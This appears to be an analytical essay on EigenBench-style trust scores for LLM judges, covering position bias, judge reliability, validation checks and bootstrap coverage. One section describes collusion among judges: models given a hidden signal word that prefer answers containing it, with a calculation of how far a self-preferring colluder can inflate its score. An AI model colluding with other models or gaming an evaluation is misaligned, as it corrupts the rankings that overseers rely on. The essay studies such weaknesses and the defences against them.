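### Judges that favour a position

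No constitution favors an answer for appearing first, so a verdict that depends on the order of the answers is a mistake, whatever the score is supposed to measure. EigenBench tested this with five small judges that could not declare ties. When the judges wrote no reflections, 21% to 45% of pairs got contradictory verdicts when the answers were swapped. Reflections reduced this to 15% to 28%, with an average of about 21%.

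Larger judges make the same mistake. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges, each of which compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When ties were not allowed, GPT-OSS-120b gave contradictory verdicts for 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 53%.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a broader audit of 21 judges, reports much smaller numbers. It measures how far the win rate of the first-placed answer is from 50%, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. The distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, 5.3 for GPT-4.1 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. In EigenBench's test, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the first answer in both orders for 5% of pairs and the second for 10%. That puts the first answer's win rate only 2.5 points from 50%, although 15% of the pairs got contradictory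 verdicts.

EigenBench turns contradictory verdicts into ties, which keeps a judge's preference for one answer position from favouring any model but can shrink the gaps between scores. In a hypothetical example, a judge prefers model A's answer to model B's on 70% of scenarios, but on a random 20% of scenarios its verdict depends only on the order of the answers. After the correction, the record has 56% wins for A, 24% wins for B and 20% ties. A's share of this judge's trust falls from 0.70 to 0.66, and the gap between two models judged this way shrinks from 147 to 115 Elo points. The distortion is smaller if the contradictions occur mainly between answers of nearly equal quality, where a tie is a fair verdict.

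The bootstrap can't reveal such a bias, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time looks reliable. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 and a strong preference for one position. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also distinguishes a judge's consistency from its agreement with people. Its two judges repeated their own verdicts 97.3% and 92.3% of the time, but these rates don't measure whether human raters would have agreed with them.

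### Judges that favour one another

A developer could try to raise a model's score by training it to put a secret signal in its answers and to prefer answers that contain the signal. Biologists call the natural version the greenbeard effect, after an imagined gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others with green beards.

Chang and colleagues simulated this with personas for GPT 4.1 Mini. They started with three ordinary personas (neutral, corporate and Taoist), then added up to five identical ones told to use the word "plebeian" in every answer and to prefer answers containing it. These colluders' scores rose quickly as more were added. The ordinary personas' scores hardly changed, even when the colluders outnumbered them.

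That stability shows only that the colluders didn't disturb the order among the ordinary personas, because Chang and colleagues adjusted those personas' scores to keep their group's average fixed. The ordinary personas may still have lost some of their share of the trust. The colluders also disobeyed their instructions some of the time, and Chang and colleagues expect that with a more forceful prompt they would dominate the ranking once they became a majority.

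In principle, they wouldn't even need a majority. Take three honest judges who divide their trust equally among four models, and one colluder who puts a share s of its trust in itself. Solving t = tT gives the colluder a score of 0.25 / (1.25 − s):

| Colluder's trust in itself | Its trust score | Its score if all judges counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
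| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.43 |

Weighting judges by their own scores does little harm when self-preference is moderate, but a lot when it is nearly total. This may be why colluders that only half obeyed their instructions did limited damage in the experiment. A bootstrap interval around the 0.89 could still be very narrow.

EigenBench leaves out a defence from the original EigenTrust algorithm, which often relies on pre-trusted peers to resist malicious groups, according to *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026). If 15% of the weight in each round went to the three honest judges, the colluder's score in the last row would fall from 0.89 to 0.55. ValueArena instead mixes in equal weights for all judges, which at the same 15% would reduce the score to 0.64.

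### Whether kinder models judge kindness better

EigenBench weights each judge by its own score, on the premise that better-aligned models are better judges. Chang and colleagues call this the key insight of their method.

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) provides the best evidence for a link between how well a model answers and how well it judges. Liu, Liu and Cohan ranked 15 models twice, once by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a baseline's, and once by how well their verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.971 on Arena-Hard, which consists of difficult technical requests, and 0.839 on AlpacaEval, which has more open-ended ones.

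The link may be weaker in EigenBench. Both rankings used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard, so a model with similar preferences would do well in both. Liu and colleagues also discarded every pair on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order was reversed. This removed 51% of the Arena-Hard cases and 58% of the AlpacaEval ones, and the correlation was considerably lower without the filter. Their study also measured general helpfulness, and a capable model may give better answers and better verdicts for the same reason. That need not be true for a value such as conservatism.

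A model's skill at judging also varies between tasks. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on a benchmark of human preferences and 20th on one with objectively correct answers.

To see how much the premise matters in a study, an analyst can average the rows of T with equal weights and compare the result with the trust scores. In the three-model example, A's trust score is about 4 Elo points higher than its equal-weight average. If the difference is small compared with the width of the interval, readers can ignore the premise. If it is large, the report should give both scores.

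### Checks against people and an answer key

In the first of two external checks, Chang and colleagues placed seven people and eight language models in the same fitted model and measured how far apart these judges were. The average distance was 0.3133 between people and 0.3130 between people and language models, which suggests that a language model disagrees with a person about as much as another person does.

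The figure for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those seven zeros among the 49 entries, the average rises to 0.366, so the people were further from one another than from the models. This favors the models even more, but part of the gap may be noise, because each person gave only about 400 verdicts and random error in two people's fitted preferences increases the measured distance between them. An average distance also can't show whether the models share a bias. Eight models with the same blind spot could be as close to the average person as eight models with none. ValueArena's documentation warns that "systematic agreement across the pool still shows up as 'truth'".

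The other check uses GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Fifteen models answered the questions and judged one another without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking had a Kendall distance of 12 from the ranking by correct answers, meaning that 12 pairs of models were in the opposite order. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so Kendall's tau is

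(93 − 12) / 105 = 0.771

which matches the reported 0.77. Of all possible orderings of 15 models, about five in a million are this close to the correct one.

EigenBench can therefore recover most of an objective ranking from verdicts alone. Some of the 12 reversals may be errors in the answer-key ranking, since an accuracy near 50% on 448 questions has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. But a random ordering is easy to beat, and the premise about judges is most plausible here, because a model that can solve a physics problem can also check another model's solution. The result gives less support to rankings on kindness, and it doesn't test the intervals.

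The models' self-ratings disagreed with their EigenBench trust scores on both kindness and conservatism. On kindness, Grok 4 gave itself 7 out of 7 but came fourth of five on EigenBench, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating and came second. On conservatism, the self-ratings put the five models in the exact reverse order of their trust scores. The two methods measure different things, and the disagreement doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

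### Simulating the coverage of a trust-score interval

Bias from judges or prompts needs outside evidence, but an analyst can test by simulation whether the interval handles sampling error correctly. Studies of simple averages have found poor bootstrap coverage in small samples, and a trust score passes through several more steps. The test works as follows:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model to the real comparisons and keep every judge's ratings and tie parameter.
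2. For each simulated scenario, draw a random shift for every model from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Add the shift to all judges' ratings of that model on that scenario. It represents an answer that turned out unusually well or badly.
3. Generate verdicts from the shifted ratings, with the same number of scenarios, pairs, judges, orders and criteria as in the real study.
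4. Run the complete interval procedure on the simulated data, including the bootstrap over whole scenarios.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and count how often each model's interval contains the known score.

The analyst should choose σ so that the simulated data have about the same design effect as the real data. If the two models are equally good and there are no ties, a σ of 0.5 produces a correlation of about 0.1 between two verdicts on the same pair of answers. The analyst may also need to add a further shift shared by verdicts on different criteria, because too little dependence makes the simulated problem easier than the real one.

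The known score is the one the simulated pipeline converges to, not the trust score from step 1. Random shifts between scenarios bring the average win rates closer to 50%, which brings the scores closer together. With a σ of 0.5 and no ties, a rating difference of 0.4 corresponds to a gap of 69 Elo points before the shifts and 62 after them. An analyst who used 69 as the truth would find that a correct 20-point interval for the gap contains 69 only about 72% of the time. The analyst can find the right value by running the pipeline once on a very large simulated dataset, such as a million scenarios with one comparison each.

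If the true coverage is 95%, the observed coverage in S simulations has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / S):

| Simulations | Standard error | Results compatible with 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 points | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| 500 | 1.0 point | 93.1% to 96.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 93.6% to 96.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.3 points | 94.4% to 95.6% |

A thousand simulations are enough to detect a serious problem. An 80% chance of detecting that true coverage is 94% rather than 95% would require about 3,900 simulations. With 1,000 simulated datasets and 1,000 resamples of each, the test takes a million refits but no model calls. Using 1,000 resamples instead of 5,000 lowers coverage by only about 0.1 percentage points.

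Misses above and below the interval are worth recording separately, since each should occur in about 2.5% of simulations and a skewed distribution can produce too many on one side. The analyst should also compute an interval by resampling single verdicts. With a design effect of 3.9, this interval should contain the known score only about 68% of the time. If it does so 95% of the time, the simulated scenarios probably contain too little dependence.

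An analyst can also use the simulation to test particular weaknesses, for example by generating data from a model with d = M and fitting one with d = 2, or by giving some judges the order bias found in the real data. The simulation can't detect a bias that the analyst didn't include.

### What to report with a trust score

A reader needs enough detail to know which quantity the score estimates and which errors the interval includes. Karmakar and Chatterjee note that evaluation reports almost never state where in the prompt the instruction appears, though it changed some of their accuracies by tens of points. They also found a fault in their own scoring code, which had made models seem to fail a science benchmark when the code was misreading their answers. A report on trust scores should state:

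- **The setup:** the source of the scenarios, the full text of the constitution, every model and judge with its version, and all prompts.
- **The data:** the numbers of scenarios and comparisons, how the study assigned judges, and the shares of ties, contradictory verdicts and replies that the code could not read.
- **The fit:** the number of dimensions d and how the analyst chose it.
- **The interval:** the unit of resampling, the number of resamples, the type of interval and its Monte Carlo error.
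- **The stopping rule:** the target, the cap and any looks at the results along the way.
- **Comparisons between models:** an interval for each difference that the report mentions, with the correction for the number of pairs.
- **Sensitivity:** the scores with another source of scenarios, with another wording and with each model left out in turn. Leaving out a model requires only a refit without its answers and verdicts.
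- **Coverage:** the result of the simulation, with the σ that the analyst used.

The sensitivity results should be reported separately from the interval, because the interval reflects the sampling of scenarios, while the sensitivity results show how the score changes with a different dataset or wording of the constitution. For an invented model in the five-model example, the main result might read: "On 1,125 r/AskReddit questions, with 18,000 comparisons, the model's universal kindness score is 1512, with a 95% interval of 1502 to 1522 from 5,000 resamples of whole scenarios. The score is 1547 with AIRiskDilemmas and ranges from 1496 to 1521 across four wordings of the constitution."
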